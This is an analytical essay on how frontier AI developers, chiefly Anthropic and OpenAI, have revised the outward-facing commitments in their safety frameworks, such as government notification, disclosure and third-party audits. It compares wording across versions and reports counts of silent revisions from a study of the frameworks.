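# Why outward-facing AI safety commitments are the easiest for developers to cut

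## What developers promise outsiders, and how they can change it

A safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models says how it will check them for severe risks and what it will do if it finds any. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the time, most of which share a basic design. The developer sets thresholds for capabilities it considers dangerous, such as helping someone with ordinary technical training make a biological weapon, and tests its models against them. If a model comes close to a threshold, the developer promises to add safeguards, such as filters against misuse and tighter security around the model's weights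 (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy). If the safeguards fall short, many developers promise to hold back the model's release or stop developing it.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September of that year. Also in 2023, the UK government asked AI companies to publish their safety policies and issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* alongside the request. Sixteen companies agreed to publish theirs at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government published their joint pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May, and four more signatories have since joined.

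Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes a promise to outsiders from the Seoul pledge. The companies promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their other pledges, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They were still to share what they withheld with trusted actors, including their home governments. The signatories did not specify who would judge what was disproportionate, which in practice leaves the judgement to each company.

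### Who can amend a framework

A developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, "voluntary" and "a living document". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board of directors decides whether to approve them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic has described as an external body. Governments, outside researchers and the public, to whom Anthropic makes its outward-facing promises, have no part in the procedure. The company promises them only that it will publish the new version and a record of the differences by the day the new version takes effect.

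Developers often revise their safety frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and counted nine versions for Anthropic between September 2023 and July 2026, five for xAI and four for Google DeepMind. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version label, mostly to fix typographical and similar errors. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must send each update to its AI Office. Developers can meet both requirements without getting anyone's permission for the change.

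Some edits to a framework only reword or renumber it, while others change what the developer has promised. Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, however loosely. A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the promise covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the developer, how much the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. A material change is "silent" if the developer's own account of the revision does not identify it, whatever the motive. Sometimes a promise is relocated, meaning that it leaves the framework but survives in another document, such as one a company writes to comply with a law.

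### Promises to outsiders and limits on the developer

An outward-facing commitment is a promise meant to benefit people outside the company. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, had three kinds in one short section.

A disclosure commitment is a promise to publish information. In its policy, Anthropic promised to "publicly release key information related to the evaluation and deployment" of its models, leaving out sensitive details. It intended to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it deployed a model, and to release information periodically on possible breaches of the policy.

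In a notification commitment, a developer promises to tell a government or some other named body when a stated event occurs. Anthropic promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than the company's baseline. The recipient and the trigger are fairly definite, but to check such a promise, an outsider must learn both that the event happened and whether the developer sent the notice.

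A consultation commitment is a promise to seek outside views or give outsiders access. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it would "solicit input from external experts in relevant domains" when developing and conducting its assessments. It also promised to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it had followed its own procedures.

An internal limit, by contrast, restricts the developer's own work. Anthropic promised that if a model in training turned out to be at least as capable as one that already needed stricter safeguards, labelled ASL-3, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Engineers would notice a pause at once, so the company planned to warn the staff concerned that pauses might come and to run exercises to prepare for them. It made no comparable preparations for notifying a government agency, and would hardly have needed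 to.

The two sorts of promise overlap more than their definitions suggest, because much of what a developer publishes begins as an internal document. Under version 2.2, staff wrote a report on each model's capabilities for the chief executive. The board and the trust also received it, and the public got a summary. If Anthropic had stopped publishing the summary, the chief executive, the board and the trust could still have read the report. Notification affects the company's work even less, since it may take only a single message. Consultation affects it more, because experts' comments feed into the assessments, and the people who run the assessments may come to rely on those comments. If outward-facing promises are easy to cut because nobody inside depends on them, one would expect notification to be the easiest of the three to cut and consultation the hardest.

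Existing counts sort promises somewhat differently. Zhu puts publication in one category, and outside testing, government access and audits in another. METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. But its accountability category includes oversight by a company's own board, so finding such provisions in all twelve is little evidence of promises to outsiders.

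### From "will" to "may"

Promises also differ in how firmly they bind, and Zhu ranks them by their wording. "Must", "will", "commit to" and the plain present tense ("we publish") rank highest, followed by "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage".

Anthropic's current policy has examples of the upper three. "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" is a promise that anyone can check by date. The company will also "aim to minimize redactions" in the public version, which commits it only to an effort, so a heavily redacted report would not necessarily breach it. If an employee's report that the company has violated its policy proves well founded and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic "will promptly notify the Board" and "may provide public notice of the same". The policy therefore promises to tell the directors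 about the violation but leaves telling the public optional. One sentence does not establish a pattern, but this one is consistent with promises to outsiders being the weaker ones.

Similarly, in the consultation clause of version 2.2, Anthropic committed to seeking outside experts' views while it carried out its assessments, but wrote only that it "may also" seek them before making its final decisions on those assessments, when the experts' views might have changed the outcome.

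However, the verb is only a rough guide to how firm a commitment is. Anthropic now writes that it "will work toward a practice of seeking" external review of its risk reports, which is a fairly weak commitment despite the "will". A developer can also keep the verb and narrow what it covers. Most of the material changes in Zhu's collection are changes of scope, actor or consequence, which a reader who watched only for "will" turning into "may" would miss.

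Soft wording is not limited to promises made to outsiders. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. They found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. They suggest the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own learning about risk than as a means for outsiders to hold it to account. If so, many outward-facing promises were weak before anyone revised them.

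### The claim and its rival

The claim that outward-facing promises are the easiest to cut combines three propositions, any of which could be true without the others.

1. No internal constituency: nobody inside the company has work, a budget or standing that depends on the promise, so nobody resists its removal.
2. High cost of keeping: the promise exposes the developer to legal liability, helps its competitors or reveals information that attackers could use.
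3. Little visible effect of removal: once the promise has gone, staff do much the same work as before.

Cost gives developers a motive to cut a promise, while the lack of defenders and visible effects explains why they would meet little resistance. On cost alone, the claim that outward-facing commitments are the easiest to cut looks wrong, because halting training is far more expensive than sending a letter to a government agency. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that any company that pauses loses ground to competitors who won't, and that the pressure to weaken commitments grows with the commercial stakes. This argument applies to internal limits at least as much as to disclosure. Anthropic, for example, cut an internal limit in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral promise to pause, in the same revision that introduced its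 published Risk Reports.

Showing that outward-facing commitments are the easiest to cut requires comparing the share of them that developers drop with the share of internal commitments they drop. A list of abandoned disclosure promises is not enough, however long. If a developer drops five of its ten promises to outsiders and ten of its twenty internal limits, it has cut half of each kind, but a critic who looked only at the promises to outsiders would wrongly conclude that they were easier to cut. The comparison also has to be between promises of similar firmness, since a vague promise may be easier to drop than a precise one, whoever benefits from it. It has to count additions too, because a developer that replaces a report with a fuller one has not turned away from outsiders.

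Evidence about who defends a commitment would come from inside the companies. The claim that outward-facing commitments are the easiest to cut would gain support if staff objected when a company dropped a pause commitment but nobody objected when it dropped a notification commitment. The claim would be weaker if employees used public promises as leverage over their own management, and there is some reason to expect that they do. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals partly as a "forcing function" for work that competes with commercial priorities, and staff who want that work done have a reason to want the goals public.

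Two kinds of evidence could show whether developers drop promises because of cost: what they say when they drop one, and whether the dropped promises are the expensive ones. Exceptions already written into the promises complicate the cost explanation. Anthropic reserves the right to redact its risk reports for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, for public safety and for privacy. A developer with that right can reduce much of the cost of disclosure by withholding the sensitive parts. If it deletes the whole promise instead, cost may still be the reason, but the explanation must also show why redaction was not enough. Some deletions may have a more creditable motive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

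Whether removing a promise to publish has visible effects depends on whether the company keeps publishing. If it does, its staff's work has not changed, and outsiders have lost an assurance but so far no information. If it stops, outsiders lose information too, and its employees' jobs may or may not change.

The rival explanation, the redundancy view, is that developers could drop voluntary promises because laws or agreements with government testing bodies now do the same job. If so, there is no need to ask who inside the company would have defended them. For this view to hold, the replacement must have been in place, or at least certain, when the promise was dropped. It must also commit the developer just as firmly to giving the same information to the same recipient on the same trigger. A law that makes a developer publish its framework does not replace a promise to alert an agency when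 a particular model crosses a threshold. Moving a promise into a compliance document supports the redundancy view only if its content is kept, and Gallagher argues that the document Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's law is significantly thinner than its voluntary framework.

The two explanations can also be hard to distinguish. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. A developer might respond by removing promises that go beyond what the law requires. The law would then have caused the cut without replacing the promises, but the dates alone would make them look redundant. Promises with no counterpart in any law or government agreement are the most useful for telling the explanations apart, because redundancy gives a developer no reason to drop them.

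## Which promises to outsiders were dropped, weakened or added

Anthropic and OpenAI each rewrote most of their promises to outsiders in a single revision. OpenAI replaced the December 2023 beta version of its framework with version 2 on 15 April 2025, and Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Both companies cut some promises and added others, and neither listed all the cuts in its changelog.

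### Anthropic's notice to the US government

The clearest loss is Anthropic's promise to notify the US government. Whether notice was required depended on how the company graded its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines an AI Safety Level (ASL) as a set of protections that a model must have.

ASL-2 was the baseline for every Anthropic model when version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Under it, Anthropic trained its models to refuse harmful requests, published a description of each significant new model, and kept security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 applied once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or once Anthropic could no longer rule this out. It called for safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It also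 called for security that would stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies from stealing the model's weights, though not a state programme aimed specifically at Anthropic. Anthropic expected this security to occupy about 5 to 10 per cent of its staff.

Anthropic promised to notify the government once a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2. The promise set no deadline and did not specify what the notice should contain, so Anthropic could have kept it by sending a single sentence after the model's release.

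Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) does not include the clause, and neither does version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest version on 2 December 2026. The closest provision in either version is a plan for models that could help well-resourced teams develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic would identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, draft policy recommendations and share them with policymakers. It would not necessarily tell them that a particular model could provide such help.

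Anthropic does not direct readers of version 3.0 or 3.4 to a government notice anywhere else, though it may have moved the notice rather than dropped it. The company deals with legal requirements that go beyond its policy in "separate documents", and Zhu found that it moved its security-audit commitments into a compliance document without mentioning this in its account of the revision. Changes to the promises in its Frontier Compliance Framework are also hard to track. According to Zhu, Anthropic issued four versions of that document between December 2025 and July 2026 and withdrew the first three, so readers have only the company's own list of what changed.

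Anthropic promised a notice if "a model" needed stronger protections than ASL-2, which on its face covers every later model, including the first to need ASL-4. Arguably, the promise had served its purpose once Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, since officials would then have learned little from hearing that another model needed more than ASL-2. But if the company thought the trigger was out of date, it could have raised it from ASL-2 to ASL-3.

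Anthropic may also have had a drafting reason. In version 3.0 it stopped using safety levels to define future safeguards because it had found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". A notice tied to a safety level makes little sense without the levels, but Anthropic kept its capability thresholds and could have tied the notice to those.

Version 2.2 also had a softer promise to the government, in a footnote. If Anthropic decided not to release a model but kept training it or used it in a limited way, the company expected it would "likely" share evaluation details with a US agency instead of publishing a summary. The replacement in version 3.0 is stronger in most respects. When Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes its risk analysis within 30 days of that determination.

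The new promise does not cover a model that is still in training and that staff have not begun to use, nor information too sensitive to publish. A confidential notice to the government would have been most useful in those cases, since officials can read public announcements themselves. By version 3.4, Anthropic had also narrowed the trigger to risks from misaligned AI systems and from automated research, so an internal model whose added danger lay only in biological weapons would no longer set it off. The changelog's closest description of this change, in an entry from May 2026, is that the update "refines our approach to off-cycle updates".

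Version 3.0 also omits a smaller plan. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it kept confidential lists of weapons-related capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and that it planned to share them with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

### How Anthropic explained the rewrite

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to record "any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The log entry for version 3.0 describes the update as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to an announcement for a summary. In that announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was adding measures to increase "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". The company published a marked-up comparison alongside version 2.2 and every version since 3.1, but not alongside 3.0, which changed the most. Zhu found that Anthropic explained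 at length why it had loosened the commitments it used to make regardless of what its competitors did. The company described other changes only by type.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defended the rewrite on the day of its release. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

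However, the warning in version 2.2 was about safeguards, and it came with a promise to outsiders. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards because a competitor had gone ahead without them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation. Anthropic had therefore planned to tell outsiders more if it loosened its internal limits.

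Part of that plan survives in version 3.0. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are as dangerous. If it relies on such a comparison to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it will report what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. It also says it will "strive" to advance its safety recommendations through policy advocacy. It no longer promises to invest significantly in persuading the government and now promises only to report whatever efforts it made.

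### Weaker promises on breaches and expert advice

Anthropic also weakened its promise to publish its failures. In version 3.0, it replaced the periodic releases of version 2.2 with optional public notice of confirmed breaches that involve a material safety risk.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, according to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026). It had also run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin its policy required. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, so under the current clause it would not have to consider notifying the public about them.

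The company's new Risk Reports partly fill this gap. Each must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report and any published safety goals the company missed. It is unclear whether late or incomplete testing would count as either.

Anthropic had also intended to publish, "where possible", the test results that would show that a model was no longer safe to keep under ASL-2. Outsiders could then have compared later results with a standard set in advance. Anthropic dropped this plan fairly openly, writing in version 3.0 that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It strengthened its promise to publish plans for future safeguards, which it had posted in October 2024 as non-binding descriptions. These plans now appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals there are still not binding,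 but Anthropic promises to grade its progress against them in public.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic weakened its promise on expert advice overall. In version 2.2, it firmly promised to consult experts during its assessments. In version 3.0, it wrote instead that it "will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties" on a draft Risk Report. The word "usually" weakens the promise, and Anthropic may now consult experts only after it has done the testing. But their feedback may have more influence. Under version 2.2, Anthropic generally sought outside feedback on its reports to improve its future methods, and considered itself "likely" to seek it before a decision only on high-stakes issues. Now the chief executive receives any external feedback with the draft, before he approves it.

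Anthropic kept, almost word for word, its promise of a yearly third-party review of its compliance with its own procedures. If the company had been cutting whatever took the most effort, it would more likely have cut this review than a notice to a government agency. Neither version includes a promise to publish the reviewer's findings.

Anthropic also made a small change to when it publishes future revisions. It used to promise to publish a new version before any changes took effect, but now promises only to publish it "prior to or on" the effective date, so the public may get no advance warning.

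### What Anthropic added

The largest addition is Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Under version 2.2, it promised summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model, and expected to post updates on its plans every 6 to 12 months.

A Risk Report also has to contain more. In it, Anthropic must set out the threats it considered, its evaluation results, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains after them. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Version 2.2 did not require Anthropic to publish such a judgement.

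Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release, so a new model may go longer without one. The company must publish a separate discussion of a new model's risks only if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. It mentions that system cards, the documents it publishes about individual models, accompany each release. Publishing such a document was a required safeguard under ASL-2, but Anthropic no longer lists it as one.

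Anthropic's list of permitted reasons for redacting a Risk Report is open-ended, but since July 2026 the company has promised to say whenever it redacts something and to try to give a brief reason each time.

Version 3.0 also introduced published external review. Anthropic gives one or more outside organisations a nearly complete copy of a Risk Report and asks them to publish their criticisms within 30 days. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers must keep confidential information out of their comments but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. Version 2.2 gave outsiders no comparable chance to see the company's evidence and publicly criticise its reasoning.

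Anthropic is firmly committed to such a review only when a report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, which at first meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that an outside safety researcher could not properly judge its conclusions from the public version. Requiring both makes some sense, since outsiders can assess a fairly complete report for themselves, but it also lets Anthropic publish a heavily redacted report on a less capable model without any outside review. In a table of its planned measures, the company leaves out the redaction condition when it describes the review of its most capable models, but it adds in a footnote that the table creates no separate plans.

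People at Anthropic decide whether the model is capable enough. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide on redactions. Staff who see the full report can object if they think the public version hides too much. However, Anthropic has reduced access to information for staff as well as outsiders. In July 2026, it stopped promising the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised it to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some of the material and the company's growth. The rest get a version with minimal redactions.

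Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the Trust more power over these reviews. The Trust can now request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not the two conditions hold. Anthropic must also get the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers; previously it only had to consult the Trust. The Trust also gets regular briefings. These changes constrain management, but the public benefits only indirectly, because the review can be "public or private" and Anthropic does not specify who decides which.

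A later change could weaken external review. Anthropic may now divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, provided that at least one of them sees each section. This may produce better technical comments, but it might also mean that no outside reviewer sees enough to judge the overall level of risk.

In July 2026, Anthropic also revised what counts as highly capable, so its promise of a review would apply less often even though the promise itself is unchanged. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration. It decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made AI research dramatically faster than it would be without them, but other obstacles kept the overall pace of progress constant. In that case, Anthropic could redact its report heavily without having to provide a review, unless its models could also replace all its research scientists and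 engineers at a competitive cost.

On balance, version 3.0 offers the general public more than version 2.2 did, at least on paper. The US government is worse off because it lost a promise made specifically to it. Anthropic's rewrite is therefore hard to describe as a general retreat from commitments to outsiders.

### OpenAI's audits and access

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction on outside scrutiny. Its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023), listed three promises under the heading "Accountability". "Qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its risk evaluations and the corresponding safeguards. The company would "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. It would also hold safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year.

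OpenAI's promise of audits let an advisory group of its own staff decide how often they took place. The company could therefore have made audits rare, but it could not have skipped them entirely without breaking the promise.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) leaves outside testing of models to the company's discretion. If OpenAI judges that a release needs deeper testing for dangerous capabilities, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model "when available and feasible". A similar clause covers outside stress tests of its safeguards. OpenAI's advisory group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence it receives.

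OpenAI no longer promises researchers or governments access, though it could still give them as much as before. The US government appears in version 2 mainly as a source of feedback "where appropriate" and as a body to consult about nuclear and radiological risks.

OpenAI listed twelve key changes in its changelog. One was that it would "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards. Of the three promises in the old list, this was the only one OpenAI mentioned, and it concerned the company's own staff. OpenAI did not mention the audits or, as Zhu points out, the change to external access.

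The changelog's omission of the other two changes is only weak evidence that OpenAI hoped nobody would notice them, because it also left out an improvement. In the beta version, OpenAI had promised to make its reports and decisions visible to the board and, with some redactions, to staff, but not to publish them. In version 2, it wrote that it "will release information about our Preparedness Framework results" for major deployments, including the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for going ahead. For models above its "High" capability threshold, it will also describe its safeguards. It may redact or summarise the results and safeguards to protect safety or its intellectual property.

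OpenAI gave the public more information but less reason to trust it. The beta version called for audits "to ensure accurate reporting of results". Readers of OpenAI's published results today have no assurance that an outsider has checked them, unless the company chose to arrange a check.

OpenAI kept a firm role for outside auditors in one area, security. For models above the High threshold, it requires third parties to audit its security controls regularly and promises to publish a summary of the findings. It also added a promise that if it lowers its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable protections, it will publicly acknowledge the change and share information to show that its own safeguards are still stronger.

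OpenAI kept its promise of security audits but made audits of its risk evaluations optional. Security audits help the company protect its models from theft, and its security staff can use the findings, whereas audits of risk evaluations mainly reassure outsiders. We would expect this outcome if promises survive when somebody inside the company wants them.

The two companies' revisions fit less well with the expectation that notification is the easiest kind of promise to cut and consultation the hardest. Anthropic roughly followed this pattern, dropping its promise to notify the government and keeping a weaker promise to consult experts. OpenAI did not, because it added a promise to publish and made outside audits and access optional, even though these involve its staff far more than a notice would.

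### The White House commitments

Both companies also removed their frameworks' ties to the voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Those commitments included outside testing of their models and sharing information about risks with governments.

In March 2025 Anthropic removed the White House voluntary commitments from its transparency page. This did not amount to withdrawing them, and two months later Anthropic still wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy "helps satisfy our Voluntary White House Commitments". The same sentence referred to the pledge companies made in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic left the sentence out of version 3.0, and it is still absent from version 3.4.

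OpenAI had earlier dropped its own reference to the July 2023 commitments. In 2023, it called its framework "one more way" in which it was meeting them. Version 2, which OpenAI published about a month after Anthropic edited its web page, does not mention them. Neither company recorded the deletion in its changelog.

These references did not oblige either company to do anything further, so deleting them took little from outsiders directly. But they connected each framework to a pledge that the company had made with competitors and a government. A developer cannot rewrite such a pledge by itself, though it can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes. Someone who reads only the current frameworks would not learn that these pledges exist.

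### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other developers' revisions differ in direction. Zhu traced every commitment from one version of a framework to the next and counted how many became weaker or stronger. Promises that a developer removed or relocated counted as weaker.

When Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to 3.0, it weakened 17 commitments, strengthened 7 and added 8. In version 3.1, published in 2026, it weakened 6, strengthened 10 and added 11. Meta mostly expanded its commitments in its 2026 revision, from version 1.1 to version 2, adding 57 and strengthening 13 while weakening 11. Microsoft weakened 9 in its 2026 revision, strengthened 4 and added 8.

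xAI weakened 17 commitments between February and August 2025, strengthened 10 and added 7. In its next revision, in December 2025, it weakened only one, strengthened three and added five. In June 2026 it weakened 24, strengthened 10 and added 10. It published no account of any of these changes, so outsiders have no explanation from the company to weigh.

These figures cover every commitment in a framework, including internal limits and security measures as well as promises to outsiders. Meta could have weakened some of its promises to outsiders while expanding its framework overall, and xAI could have left its promises to outsiders unchanged. The counts do rule out a steady decline at every company, since Google DeepMind and Meta each made a revision in which the stronger and new commitments clearly outnumbered the weaker ones.

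### The wording before and after

The table lists the main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's earlier wording is from version 2.2 (May 2025) and its later wording from version 3.0 (February 2026), unless the table gives another date. OpenAI's earlier wording is from the beta version (December 2023) and its later wording from version 2 (April 2025).

| Promise | Earlier wording | Later wording | Developer's explanation | Outcome |
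|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: notice to the US government | "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" | None | None in the changelog | Dropped |
| Anthropic: information on unreleased models | "will likely instead share evaluation details" with a US agency | Will publish a discussion within 30 days if a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks | None in the changelog | Public disclosure replaced private disclosure; Anthropic later narrowed the trigger |
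| Anthropic: breaches of the policy | "will also periodically release information" | "may provide public notice" | None in the changelog | Weakened |
| Anthropic: expert advice | "will solicit input from external experts" | "will usually also seek feedback" | None in the changelog | Weaker wording, but feedback arrives before approval |
| Anthropic: yearly compliance review | "will commission a third-party review" | Same | Not needed | Kept |
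| Anthropic: reports on risk | "summaries of related Capability and Safeguards reports" | "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | More transparency and accountability | Strengthened |
| Anthropic: published external review | None | Required for significantly redacted reports on highly capable models; since April 2026, also at the Trust's request, in public or private | Reviewers' judgements should carry weight with the public and staff | Added |
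| OpenAI: audits of risk evaluations | "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties" | Third-party evaluation if OpenAI deems it warranted, "when available and feasible" | None in the changelog | Weakened |
| OpenAI: outside access to models | "continue to enable external research and government access" | No promise of access beyond the same optional evaluations | None in the changelog | Weakened for researchers, dropped for governments |
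| OpenAI: publication of results | None | "will release information about our Preparedness Framework results" | To make the public aware of what frontier AI can do | Added |
| Both: link to the White House commitments | "helps satisfy" (Anthropic); "one more way" of meeting them (OpenAI) | None | None in either changelog | Reference dropped |

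## What counts of framework changes show

Anthropic and OpenAI weakened some promises to outsiders and added others, but they weakened much else at the same time. Zhu's September 2026 study is the first systematic attempt to follow every kind of commitment through successive revisions at several companies, though Zhu mainly asked how much a reader could learn about each change from the company's own account of it.

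### How Zhu traced each commitment

Seven of the twelve developers with published frameworks have issued more than one labelled version, which gives nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full. Five of the others are Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

Zhu matched each older commitment to the newer passage that governed the same thing, and counted any newer commitment with no older counterpart as an addition. This produced 710 rows.

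Two of the coding rules matter for promises to outsiders. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Anthropic's promise on expert advice would probably be such a case. Under the other rule, dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is a material change, because the list defines what the promise covers, whereas a list that begins with "for example" only illustrates it.

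Zhu then compared every material change with the company's changelog or announcement. A change counts as announced if someone who read only that account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta met this standard when it wrote that its response to high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A change is partially announced if the company mentioned the right area but not the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft, for instance, mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" when it went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve. A change is silent if the company did not mention even the general area. Posts by employees in a personal capacity do not count, so Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's rewrite does not affect the figures.

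The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form. If a revision contains M material changes, of which S are silent and P partially announced, then:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

The gap between the two rates is the share of partially announced changes. Zhu could calculate the rates for only eight of the twelve pairs because there were no accounts from xAI.

### How much changed, and how much companies announced

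Those eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which 252 (64 per cent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 per cent) on the lenient one. The 134 changes that were silent only on the strict reading make up about a third of the total. For these, a reader would have known roughly where to look but would have had to compare the two texts to find out what had changed.

The strict rate runs from 48 per cent for Google DeepMind's version 3.1 to 86 per cent for Microsoft's 2026 revision. It is 67 per cent for Anthropic's version 3.0 (58 of 86 changes) and 57 per cent for OpenAI's version 2 (24 of 42). These rates depend on how finely one divides a framework. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, the overall strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

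Companies that itemised their changes did a little better than those that described them in prose, with strict rates of 61 and 70 per cent respectively, but with so few revisions the difference could easily be chance. A redline helps more. Zhu traced one redlined revision, Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes. Without it, two would have been silent on the strict reading. Anthropic's prose did not mention one of these two at all, and that change affected which internal models a Risk Report has to cover, and so what the public gets to read.

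Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share stays between 67 and 78 per cent if any one company is left out, and it is 70 per cent without the changes that strengthened a commitment in some respects and weakened it in others.

However, that figure leaves out 173 additions, 26 of them in Anthropic's version 3.0. When these are included, weakenings make up only 48 per cent of all material changes. Additions do not necessarily cancel out weakenings, since a company may add a minor commitment and drop an important one. But "three-quarters of changes were weakenings" gives too bleak a picture of how companies changed their frameworks overall.

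Companies were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70 per cent) were silent, against 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 per cent). On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. Companies pointed readers towards both kinds of change about equally often, but they were more likely to leave out the direction when a commitment had become weaker. Zhu notes that the people who write changelogs may simply champion the new measures.

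The evidence for the strict gap is moderately good. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, although it is only two percentage points at Anthropic's version 3.0, and four of the pairs contain no more than four strengthenings each. A standard significance test gives a p-value of 0.022, but it treats each change as independent, when one person's decision about how to write a changelog can affect dozens of changes at once.

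Zhu also compared revisions before and after January 2026, when California began requiring developers to justify material modifications. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three earlier pairs and 67 per cent for the five later ones, while the lenient rate rose from 23 to 35 per cent. The share of changes that weakened a commitment, measured over all twelve pairs, fell from 78 to 72 per cent. These shifts are weak evidence of the law's effect, because the two groups contain mostly different companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, but Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56 to 67 per cent while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48. At most, the comparison shows that the new requirement did not produce an obvious improvement.

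### Promises to outsiders compared with the rest

Zhu sorted commitments into nine categories. The silent rates in the table cover only changes for which the company published an account.

| Kind of commitment | Material changes | Changes with an account | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of evaluation | 30 | 28 | 46% | 25% |
| Trigger and threshold | 69 | 60 | 60% | 18% |
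| Method of evaluation | 65 | 58 | 72% | 41% |
| Third-party involvement | 20 | 17 | 59% | 41% |
| Disclosure | 47 | 42 | 69% | 29% |
| Consequence of a result | 60 | 57 | 53% | 28% |
| Governance | 86 | 67 | 78% | 36% |
| Security | 34 | 29 | 55% | 24% |
| Mitigation | 69 | 34 | 71% | 29% |

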